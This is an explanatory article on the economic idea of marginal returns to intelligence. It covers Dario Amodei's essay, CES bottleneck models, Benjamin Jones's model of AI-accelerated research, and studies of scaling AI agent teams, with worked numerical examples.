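# Marginal returns to intelligence as an economic measure of AI progress

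## What does the marginal return to intelligence mean?

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra result, such as output, discoveries or health, that comes from a small increase in intelligence while every other input stays the same. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the idea in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what very capable AI could do for medicine, poverty and government. He uses "intelligence" to mean a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. AI could exceed the most capable people and still run into limits that more intelligence would not remove. The marginal return is a way of asking how soon AI reaches those limits in a given kind of work.

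Economists have since built formal models of the idea. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies it to the pace of research. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies it to output and wages across an economy. Both models use concepts that economists first developed to study farms and factories.

### What one more unit adds

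A factor of production is an input to making something, such as labour, land or machines. Amodei proposes adding intelligence to this list. The marginal product of a factor is the additional output from one more unit of it when the quantities of all other factors stay the same.

Amodei uses the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Suppose it has 100 pilots and 60 planes, and every flight takes one of each. A 61st plane would allow another flight, but a 101st pilot would add nothing because planes are the bottleneck. The marginal product of a pilot is therefore zero, even though no plane could fly without one. Marginal return measures the value of the next unit of an input, so a low marginal return shows very little about how much the input matters overall. If the air force acquires 200 planes, the next pilot would again add a flight.

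Most production is less rigid than this. Macmillan's *6.2 Production in the Short Run*, from an economics textbook, describes a coffee shop with one espresso machine. The first worker has the machine to herself, the second has to share it, and a fourth increases output only a little. Economists call it diminishing returns when each additional unit of a factor adds less than the one before. A second worker can sometimes add more than the first did, but with one machine, returns eventually diminish.

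Planes and pilots are complements because each needs the other to be useful. Substitutes can replace each other, as cash machines can replace bank tellers in Macmillan's *Alternative Input Combinations*. Two inputs can be both complements and substitutes. On the textbook's wheat farm, tractors replace some workers, but each tractor needs a worker to drive it. Likewise, an AI system in a laboratory could take over the data analysis and make the people who run the experiments more valuable.

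Expressing a marginal return in percentages is often helpful. An elasticity is the percentage change in a result for a one per cent change in an input, so if one per cent more pilots gave 0.3 per cent more flights, the elasticity would be 0.3. Percentages are especially attractive for intelligence because it has no agreed unit, though they do not remove that difficulty.

Whether more of an input is worth buying depends on its price as well as its marginal return. Saylor Academy's *9.2 Production Functions* explains that a firm profits from using more of an input as long as the value of the input's marginal product exceeds its cost. Even a tiny marginal return can justify a purchase if the input is nearly free.

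### A formula for bottlenecks

To describe how inputs combine, economists often use the CES production function. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two equally weighted inputs it is

Y = (0.5·P^θ + 0.5·I^θ)^(1/θ)

where Y is output, P is physical input (machines, buildings, hands, laboratory time) and I is intelligence. The exponent θ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Jones uses the same letter for it, while Kording and Marinescu write ρ. The function is a kind of average of P and I. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. As θ falls, the scarcer input counts for more, until at minus infinity only the scarcer one matters, as with the planes. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a producer swaps one input for the other when their relative price changes, is 1/(1−θ).

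When θ = −1, the value Jones uses for many of his examples, and P = 1, the formula can be read in terms of hours. Suppose one unit of work takes half an hour of thinking and half an hour of laboratory time, one after the other, and I is the speed of thinking, initially 1. Output is then one unit an hour. At I = 2, the thinking takes 15 minutes and the whole job takes 45, so output is 1.33 units an hour. At I = 10, the job takes 33 minutes and output is 1.82 units an hour. With infinitely fast thinking, the job still takes half an hour in the laboratory, so output is 2 units an hour.

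| Intelligence (I), with P = 1 | Output at θ = −1 | Marginal product at θ = −1 | Output at θ = 0.5 | Marginal product at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.017 | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 30.25 | 0.28 |
| Without limit | at most 2 | approaches 0 | no limit | approaches 0.25 |

At θ = −1, the marginal product of intelligence is 2/(I+1)², which falls from 0.5 to 0.22 to 0.017 as I rises from 1 to 2 to 10. Elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.09 over the same range. Kording and Marinescu call this saturation: output approaches a fixed ceiling as intelligence grows and the other inputs stay fixed. Doubling the scarce input, P, at I = 10 cuts the laboratory time to 15 minutes and the whole job to 18, raising output from 1.82 to 3.33. Increasing intelligence without limit from the same starting point would raise output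 only to 2.

At θ = 0.5 the two inputs are substitutes, so more thinking can replace some laboratory work, for example when a good simulation makes an experiment unnecessary. Returns still diminish, but the marginal product never falls below 0.25, so output grows without limit. Evidence for diminishing returns therefore does not establish a ceiling on output.

Even a negative θ does not settle much by itself. With P = 1 the ceiling on output is 1.41 at θ = −2, 2 at θ = −1, 4 at θ = −0.5 and 1,024 at θ = −0.1. In the last case the inputs are complements and output does saturate, but so far off that the ceiling would hardly matter in practice. The argument over AI turns on how negative θ is as well as on its sign. (The textbook definition of complements, in which more of one input raises the marginal product of the other, is looser, and the example with θ = 0.5 meets it as well. In work on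 the CES function, complements are inputs with θ below 0.)

In the formula, returns flatten because a shortage of P limits the result even as intelligence keeps growing. The AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. In remarks reproduced on the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum, so that raising it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. A bigger laboratory would ease the shortage of P but wouldn't raise Chollet's limit, which arises because thinking is already about as good as it can be.

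### Four gains under one name

So far we have used I for "intelligence" without saying what an increase in it consists of. People use "marginal return to intelligence" for at least four quantities: the gain from a smarter model, the gain from more copies of the same model, the gain from cheaper intelligence, and the gain in intelligence from more spending on training.

Amodei uses intelligence to mean both how smart minds are and how many there are. His "powerful AI" is both smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to run as millions of copies. In discussing biology, he argues that the most important discoveries could come ten times faster with many more talented researchers, then restates this as a high return to intelligence. In Jones's equations, better machines and more machines are interchangeable. A task's output is the machines' productivity multiplied by their quantity,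 so two machines do the work of one that is twice as good. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, halving the price of machines therefore speeds up research as much as doubling their productivity.

That is a fair simplification for some work, but it fails for other work because a better model may do what no number of worse models can. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has let models perform tasks they previously could not, however much computing power they were given when run.

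Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured how much running more copies of an AI agent improves the best result. They gave agents 12 long tasks, ranging from writing fast code for graphics chips to formal mathematics, and let each agent work for 12 hours. With independent copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 50 copies achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the gain from 100 copies. Simple statistics accounts for this pattern. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N runs is roughly μ + σ·√(2 ln N) when N is large. A smarter model raises μ, which raises the expected best score by the same amount at every N. Adding copies increases only the second term, which grows very slowly with N and is proportional to how much the runs differ.

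Copies can also interfere with each other. When Wang and colleagues put the agents into one large team with a shared forum, the score fell on all four tasks as the team grew from 64 agents to 100, so the marginal product of an agent was negative. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, reported that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent gets more than about 45 per cent of a task right. But they kept the total computing budget the same, so each member of a larger team had less computing. Their experiment therefore compares ways of dividing a budget, which makes the threshold weaker evidence about the effect of adding copies. *PACE* (2026) adds that tasks with high and low starting accuracy came from different benchmarks, so the 45 per cent threshold may partly reflect the kind of task.

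The price of intelligence has been changing much faster than any of this. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level and the test. In the worked example, with θ = −1 and P = 1, suppose a firm buys intelligence until its marginal product equals its price. At a price of 0.5, the firm buys one unit and produces 1. At a tenth of that price, it buys about 5.3 units and produces 1.68. After another tenfold cut, it buys 19 units and produces 1.90. Each cut leaves the firm better off, but one more unit of intelligence then adds only a tenth of what it did before. Marginal returns can therefore fall because intelligence has become abundant, even though it is still useful.

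Spending on training affects output indirectly, through intelligence. Kording and Marinescu write the marginal product of AI capital as the output gained from more intelligence multiplied by the intelligence gained from more AI capital. Either term can be small while the other is large. Their AI capital combines hardware, software, data and improvements in training, so it does not separate a smarter model from more copies of an old one. In a 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a rough rule for the second term: a model's intelligence is about the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, each equal step in intelligence requires a constant multiple of the resources needed for the step before. In the same essay, as Windows Central reported in *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*, he claimed that the social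 and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He offered no measurement to support this claim, but it is consistent with his rule, because returns to training can fall while returns to intelligence rise.

On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the return to intelligence could be high or low depending on which of the four gains is meant. The agents had to write a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check, for a score out of 100. A single agent with the small model averaged 3.5, and a team of ten averaged 23.2. One agent with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, beat such a team, so the gain from a smarter model was large. The stronger model gained little from more copies, because its runs resembled one another. Five of its runs reached 47.9, while eight teams with the small model reached 52.0 for the same money. A price cut on both models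 would probably have favoured the small one, since further runs with it could still raise the score. The experiment did not cover the cost of training, but if Altman's logarithm is roughly right, the developer of the stronger model paid a multiple of the earlier training bill for its advantage.

### Why there is no single number

Amodei asks "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" In the formula, the answer also depends on the stock of other inputs, P. At θ = −1 and I = 10, one more unit of intelligence adds 0.017 to output when P = 1 and 0.056 when P = 2. Saylor Academy makes the same point with office equipment, noting that an extra computer is very productive where there are many workers and few computers, and much less so where there are few workers and many computers.

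The marginal return to intelligence depends on the timescale because some inputs take longer to change than others. Economists call the period in which a producer can adjust only some inputs the short run, and the period in which it can adjust all of them the long run. New passenger aircraft can take five years or more to obtain, according to Saylor Academy, whereas a firm can buy shovels in a day or two. If military planes are similar, an air force with idle pilots gains nothing from another pilot this year but may gain a good deal from one in six years, after the planes it has ordered arrive. In the long run, intelligence may also help to produce the missing input.

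Returns vary by task even when the models and the computing budget are the same. Kim and colleagues found that organising agents into a team raised performance by up to 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, and lowered it by up to 70 per cent on planning problems in which each step depends on the last. Jones therefore leaves the result in his model open, so it can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as a nation's life expectancy. He expects the return to intelligence to be high in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and modest in fields that depend on experiments.

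An average over all tasks is possible in principle, but it needs weights. The natural choice is each task's share of spending, but those shares shift as intelligence improves or its price falls, so an average based on this year's shares would be out of date once the change it was meant to measure had happened.

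## Why was it proposed as a way to think about AI progress?

Amodei introduced the marginal return to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* to help him predict what could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can. It can spend days or weeks on a task by itself, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies of it run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

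### Between instant transformation and no effect

That definition covers a system's abilities, not how soon it would cure a disease. Amodei rejects the view that superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however clever the planner is. He finds it equally implausible that progress already depends so heavily on real-world data and social factors that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

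He replaces both answers with the question of how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The same question makes the marginal return attractive as an indicator of AI progress. Test scores measure what a model can do, which can be a poor guide to the difference it makes. If a laboratory's experiments already have a six-month queue, replacing a model that answers 60 per cent of biology exam questions correctly with one that answers 90 per cent may produce no more results. A small improvement in a score can also matter a great deal. In a task of 50 steps where errors are independent and a single error causes failure, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will succeed 8 per cent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed 61 per cent of the time.

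### Five limits on what intelligence can do

To answer his question for a given field, Amodei needs to know what else the field depends on. He lists five factors that limit or complement intelligence, and calls the list a guess.

The first factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because the result of each one determines the design of the next. If a cancer drug requires five rounds of experiments that take a year each, it will take at least five years to develop, even if the thinking between rounds takes no time. Amodei adds that hardware, existing software and communication with people also cause delays.

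Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

He uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are inherently unpredictable. His example is the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under each other's gravity. In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless after ten days, when the error has grown about a thousandfold. Initial measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only another ten days.

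Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although all of them work. He assumes that well-designed AI would respect such constraints.

Physical laws are the last item. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

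These factors do not all fit the formula for bottlenecks equally well. Laboratories and data behave like the physical input P, since a society can make intelligence more useful by acquiring more of them. Legislators can relax a rule on clinical trials. But for the limits set by chaos and the speed of light, there is no second input to increase.

Amodei also distinguishes short-run limits on intelligence from lasting ones. Over time, intelligence could help scientists learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals. It could also help build a larger particle accelerator, improve the clinical trial system, or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Physical laws would still limit what it could do. He therefore expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, and to dampen the effects of AI that builds better AI.

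Amodei's definition places powerful AI above the best human minds, but perhaps not far above them. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that he gives no argument for progress stopping near that level. His answer seems to be that going further would add less. The post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes his interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, in which he spoke of "the diminishing returns to intelligence" and said that in some areas he doubted a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses.

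### The argument from biology

Amodei, a former biologist, applies the idea most fully to biology, where experiments are slow, living things are complicated, and good data are scarce. He once measured proteins with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, but the results did not show which type of cell a protein had come from or where in the cell it had been. Sceptics conclude that AI can analyse biologists' data but cannot add to it or improve it.

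Amodei replies that the sceptics have the wrong kind of system in mind. He says powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, invents methods of measurement, and directs the people and robots who do the physical work. This answers the sceptics well, but it blurs the concept of marginal returns to intelligence, which requires other inputs to stay fixed. A virtual biologist that orders more experiments also uses more laboratory time. Only the gain from choosing and interpreting experiments better, with the same laboratory, is strictly a return to intelligence, and the rest is partly a return to the extra laboratory time.

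Amodei begins his case for high returns by claiming that major discoveries, which come about once a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. He gives three signs that the supply of talent limits the rate of such discoveries.

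He notes that a tiny number of researchers make major discoveries, and that often the same people do so repeatedly. He takes this as evidence of skill, since random searching would spread success more widely. If 50 major discoveries fell at random among 100,000 biologists, the expected number of pairs made by the same person would be about 0.01 (1,225 possible pairs divided by 100,000). Even a few repeat discoverers would therefore rule out the idea that every biologist had an equal chance. But if only 1,000 of those biologists had the equipment and freedom to make such a discovery, chance alone would produce about one pair. Success also brings a researcher more money and better students, which make another success more likely. The pattern is evidence against pure luck, but it does not separate the effect of intelligence from that of the other inputs successful scientists accumulate.

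Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, which he describes as part of a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s that people took another 25 years to repurpose for gene editing. The example supports his argument less than this suggests, because much of the delay was a wait for data. Researchers reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing what they were for. Biologists had many more genomes to compare by the mid-2000s, and only then did they match the stretches between the repeats to the DNA of viruses and propose that they belonged to an immune system. The editing tool followed in 2012 and 2013. Better thinking alone could probably have shortened the delay by well under ten years.

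Amodei also mentions mRNA vaccines, which were delayed for years by a lack of support from other scientists. This falls under constraints from humans on his list. Wiser funders would have helped, but a more brilliant inventor might have had just as much trouble.

Amodei's remaining sign is that successful projects are often small efforts or afterthoughts, which suggests to him that ingenuity matters more than massive funding. Judging this requires counting the failures as well. If 1,000 small projects produced 20 breakthroughs and 10 large ones produced 2, small projects would account for most of the breakthroughs, but a large project would be ten times as likely to succeed. The small successes show that those projects did not need much money, but not whether breakthroughs were limited by ingenuity or just by the number of attempts. This may matter little for Amodei's forecast, because millions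 of copies of an AI could supply attempts as well as ideas, provided that each attempt does not need its own laboratory.

### From ten times faster to a century in a decade

Amodei believes that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. At ten times the current rate, he forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He expects this to include the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan, although he says he did not use a rigorous method to arrive at his list of advances.

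He is open to even 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both mean a hundredfold acceleration or more. These views are consistent because running many projects in parallel increases the number of results without shortening the time to the first one. If every project needs three year-long rounds of experiments, a thousand projects could finish in three years, but none could finish in one.

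The forecast also assumes that biology as a whole speeds up as much as its major discoveries do. Amodei credits those discoveries with more than half of progress and holds that most of the rest follows from them. If discoveries made up half of progress and came ten times faster, while the other half continued at its present pace, the total rate would rise 5.5 times, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. But if every advance needed a discovery and then an equal period of follow-up work at today's speed, the rate would rise only 1.82 times, and ten years would bring about 18 years of progress. The forecast therefore depends on follow-up work speeding up too, which Amodei would expect because he thinks AI will perform or direct nearly everything biologists do.

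Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Weaker effects do require larger trials. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. Amodei notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he supposes that a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish.

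However, COVID vaccines were an unusually favourable case. Governments had paid for manufacturing in advance, and the disease was so common that trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the groups. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease might take years to detect even a large effect. Amodei recognises this problem with ageing, and hopes that reliable biological markers would let researchers see results sooner.

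### The older economics behind the idea

In a footnote, Amodei says the closest economic research he knows of is work on general purpose technologies and the intangible investments that complement them. A general purpose technology is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving, such as steam power, electricity or the computer. An intangible investment is spending on something useful that has no physical form, such as training, software or a new way of organising work.

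A general purpose technology often produces little until its users have changed other things. Many of the first factory owners to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. Someone who measured the return to electricity in the early years would have found it low, but it would have been wrong to conclude that electricity mattered little. An early estimate of the return to intelligence could mislead in the same way.

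The comparison with electricity has limits. A factory owner could rearrange the machines, but no company can make patients age faster or change the laws of physics. Economists can also measure a factory's electricity use in kilowatt-hours and compare it with output, while intelligence has no equivalent unit.

Amodei offers a question, a list of likely limits and some signs to look for, but no unit, index or formula for measuring returns to intelligence. He judges returns to be high for restructuring the brain, for the decisions that have made poor countries rich, and for the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia. He attaches no number to any of these judgments, so nobody can check whether the return is higher in one case than in another. He is less confident about AI's effect on poverty and economic growth than about its ability to invent technologies,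 because human constraints and complexity matter more in economies. He also sells AI, and he acknowledges that companies praising its benefits can come across as propagandists. He hopes that experts in biology, economics and other fields will write a better version of the analysis.

### Do institutions hold intelligence back more than Amodei thinks?

The economist Tyler Cowen replied briefly in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. He quoted the passage on factors of production and agreed with much of the essay, but he expects slower progress because he considers human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints more binding than Amodei does. He gave no evidence in the reply. The two can accept the same list of limits and still reach different forecasts because they weigh one of those limits differently.

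Amodei had already offered a partial answer. He wrote that medicine has an unusually good record of adoption, since people generally use drugs once companies have developed them. This addresses what happens after a drug is approved, but not the wait for approval.

Amodei has since moved closer to Cowen on that wait. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he puts the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years. A drug that entered the pipeline three years after powerful AI arrived would then reach patients in the tenth or eleventh year, at the end of his forecast period or just after it. Without reform, he writes, AI will "jam or overload" the system. He still thinks relatively simple changes would help, such as agreeing now on what evidence regulators would need before accepting a computer simulation in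 place of an animal test. He expects that governments can loosen the constraint, but his forecast now depends more explicitly on whether they do.

Amodei gives less weight to the idea that institutions will slow AI's effects on employment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he concedes that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but argues that this will only delay the effects, because start-ups will help the slow companies or replace them. The contrast makes some sense, since start-ups can compete with slow companies but not with a drug regulator.

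Amodei's medical forecast has hardly changed. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also reported there that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This acceleration should have shortened his forecast if intelligence alone set the pace of medicine. Keeping it at five to ten years makes sense if experiments and trials set much of that pace.

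Amodei uses the phrase again in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he warns that "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world", together with the speed of AI progress, could allow a government, a company or some other group to seize power by surprise. In 2024 he had mostly used high returns to explain why AI could cure diseases.

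## How much faster would research go with much smarter AI?

Amodei guessed that powerful AI would increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. A 2025 model by Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, can show what a speed-up of that size would require. It compares the rate of progress from the same research budget before and after a change in AI.

### Research as a set of tasks

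Jones divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. Machines perform a share γ of the tasks and people perform the rest. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. People can do every task, but a laboratory uses a machine wherever a dollar spent on it buys more work than a dollar spent on wages. Machine productivity, M, is an average of how good machines are at the tasks they perform.

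Jones combines the tasks with the CES function and assumes that the bottleneck exponent θ is below 0. At θ = −1, a project takes as long as all of its tasks done one after another. A laboratory can shorten any task by spending more on it, and it divides a fixed budget D to make the fastest progress it can. The rate of progress is then

k·D / [γ·(μ/M)^b + (1−γ)·(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

μ is the price of a machine, w is the wage and H is human productivity, so μ/M and w/H are the costs of a unit of machine work and a unit of human work. The constant k reflects how hard it is to make progress in the field. When θ = −1, b is one half, so the cost of a unit of progress depends on the square roots of these two costs.

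The square roots come from how the laboratory divides its money. If machine work becomes four times cheaper, the laboratory buys twice as much of it relative to human work, and its spending on machines halves relative to its spending on wages. Buying more would save little time, because the machine tasks are already quick.

Suppose people and machines each do half of the tasks, and a unit of work costs 1 from a person and 0.25 from a machine. The square roots of these costs are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75, so a unit of progress costs 0.75², or 0.5625. Machines do half of the tasks but account for only a third of the spending, because their work is cheaper. Jones starts most of his examples from these shares.

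### Better machines at the same tasks

Jones takes machines' share of research spending to be one third, because American and OECD statistics put labour's share at about two thirds. If machines become one per cent more productive, a laboratory can get the same machine work for about one per cent less, which saves about 0.33 per cent of its total budget. Progress is proportional to the budget, so spending the saving speeds up research by about 0.33 per cent. The elasticity of progress to machine productivity therefore equals machines' share of research spending.

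Machines' share of spending falls as they improve. In the example, a tenfold improvement makes research 1.68 times as fast and cuts the share to 14 per cent. A hundredfold improvement makes it 2.04 times as fast and cuts the share to 5 per cent. With infinitely productive machines, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the human tasks, but it still has to complete them. The cost of a unit of progress falls from the original 0.5625 to 0.25, which makes research 2.25 times as fast.

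Even this overstates AI's effect, since much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other machines stay as they are, infinitely capable AI speeds up research by a factor of only 1.44.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same link between elasticity and spending in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how AI contributes to AI research. They note that the link is exact only if a laboratory divides its budget well. Otherwise, an input's share of spending reflects what managers believe it is worth.

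Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish a smarter model from more computing power for running it. Jones's M measures work done, so raising it by one per cent is not the same as raising a test score by one per cent. Older estimates they cite imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, is worth 16 to 35 per cent more computing power for running AI. To turn that into a gain in research, they would need to know what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI, and they found almost no data on this.

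The one-third share also varies by field. Another estimate in their study puts researchers' pay at only about a third of the cost of training an AI model. If the other two thirds went to machines, the ceiling in Jones's formula would be 9 times instead of 2.25. But much of that money pays for computing for experiments, and smarter AI would not make experiments free.

### Taking over more tasks

AI can also speed up research by doing work that people do now. In the example, if machines took over every human task without getting better on average, all work would cost 0.25 a unit and research would again be 2.25 times as fast. If machines were only just worth using, there would be no gain, because they would cost as much as the people they replaced.

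Much larger gains require both kinds of improvement. Let h be the remaining human share, the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do (Jones writes ρ). With θ = −1 and infinitely productive machines, the greatest possible speed-up is

(h·2/3)^−2

where 2/3 is people's initial share of spending. Halving h quadruples the ceiling because people have half as many tasks to get through and the laboratory can spend twice as much on each. If machines take over 25 per cent of human tasks, the ceiling is 4 times today's rate. If they take over 90 per cent, it is 225 times.

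Jones uses the formula to ask when AI would become "transformative". In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economic growth became roughly 10 to 20 times faster with the Industrial Revolution, so Jones sets the bar at a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. At θ = −1, no level of machine productivity can achieve this until machines have taken over about 53 per cent of human tasks.

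Beyond that threshold, automating more tasks greatly reduces how productive the machines need to be. With 60 per cent of human tasks automated, machines must be about 100 times as productive as today's to speed up research tenfold. With 80 per cent automated, they must be about 10 times as productive, and with 100 per cent, 4.4 times.

All of these figures depend heavily on θ. The table applies Jones's formula to four values, with machines starting at a third of spending.

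| θ | Ceiling if machines keep to today's tasks | Ceiling after taking over 25% of human tasks | Ceiling after taking over 90% | Share of human tasks needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 58 times | 68% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 225 times | 53% |
| −0.5 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 3,375 times | 30% |
| −0.2 | 11.4 times | 64 times | 11 million times | None |

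Jones concludes that if θ is about −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, Amodei's millions of geniuses would not be transformative. Amodei could accept the formula and still expect a tenfold speed-up in biology, because the powerful AI he describes can also operate robots and laboratory equipment. But when it directs a human technician to run an experiment, the technician's work still counts towards h. The forecast therefore depends on both how clever the AI is and how much laboratory work robots can take over.

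### From a faster laboratory to faster growth

A tenfold speed-up in one field would raise the growth rate of the whole economy by less than tenfold. Suppose two industries each receive half of all spending, and productivity in both grows by 1 per cent a year. If AI raises productivity growth in one of them to 10 per cent, overall growth initially rises to 5.5 per cent. But if people need both products and cannot easily substitute one for the other, the faster industry's share of spending shrinks as its prices fall. With θ = −1 between the two products, that share drops to about a tenth after 50 years, and overall growth falls to less than 2 per cent.

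Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. He thinks health works much the same way. A cure for heart disease would extend many lives, but the people it saved could still get cancer or dementia.

He also points out that AI could matter enormously without meeting the tenfold standard. Productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year has transformed living standards since the nineteenth century. A 1.44-fold speed-up would raise growth to 2.6 per cent a year. Over 150 years, that would multiply living standards almost 50 times, compared with about 15 times at 1.8 per cent.

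This would require the faster growth to last, which another part of the model gives reason to doubt. Jones's results describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. Later progress depends on whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and he cites evidence from economic growth and computer chips that a burst of AI progress would do more at first than later. If each unit of research effort adds the same amount to productivity whatever its current level, a single 1.44-fold speed-up would eventually leave productivity 1.44 times as high as otherwise, but growing at the old rate. AI would have to keep improving to hold growth at 2.6 per cent.

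### How strong are the bottlenecks in research?

Jones offers several reasons to think that θ is near −1. One is that many projects fail if a single step goes wrong. A rocket without an engine won't fly, however good its other parts are. In the formula, zero output on one task means zero progress only if θ is 0 or below. This supports a negative θ but doesn't show whether it is closer to −1 or −0.2, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

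Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, corresponds exactly to θ = −1. The law applies to a program with a fixed set of steps, but researchers can change their steps when one becomes much faster, which would make research less rigid than the law implies. For example, if simulations took almost no time, a chemist might simulate 10,000 molecules and make only the best five, where previously she would have made 50.

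The main statistical evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They compared the impact of scientific papers and patents with the records of the people who produced them, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. θ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that the weaker members of a team had more influence on the result than the stronger ones.

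Jones acknowledges in a footnote that the study varied people, not machines. He thinks the same method applies to both, but a weak co-author may hold back a paper for reasons that have little to do with machines. For example, co-authors check each other's work and share decisions, whereas pairing a fast computer with a slow laboratory does not make the laboratory's results worse.

In the formula with two equally weighted inputs, doubling one raises output from 1 to 1.33 at θ = −1 and to 1.37 at θ = −0.5. These results differ by only 3 per cent, although the ceilings on output are 2 and 4. Data on ordinary differences between researchers can therefore fit both values of θ almost equally well, which leaves the effect of very capable AI uncertain by a factor of two. To calculate that effect, Jones has to assume that θ stays the same far outside the observed range.

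His last argument does involve machines with enormous advantages. A computer can run in a minute a large statistical regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. In a talk the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he asked whether economics had advanced ten times faster since statistical software arrived. He thought not, though he admitted that it is hard to know how to measure this. Telescopes and microscopes similarly extended human senses almost without limit, but astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter and doctors still cannot cure many diseases.

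These examples are good evidence that θ is below 0, because at 0 or above, unlimited improvement at one important task would bring unlimited progress. They are weaker evidence that θ is −1. If regression calculations had taken 10 per cent of economists' research spending before computers, making them free would have sped up economics by a factor of 1.23 at θ = −1 and 1.88 at θ = −0.2. Without a measure of progress in economics, nobody could tell which had happened.

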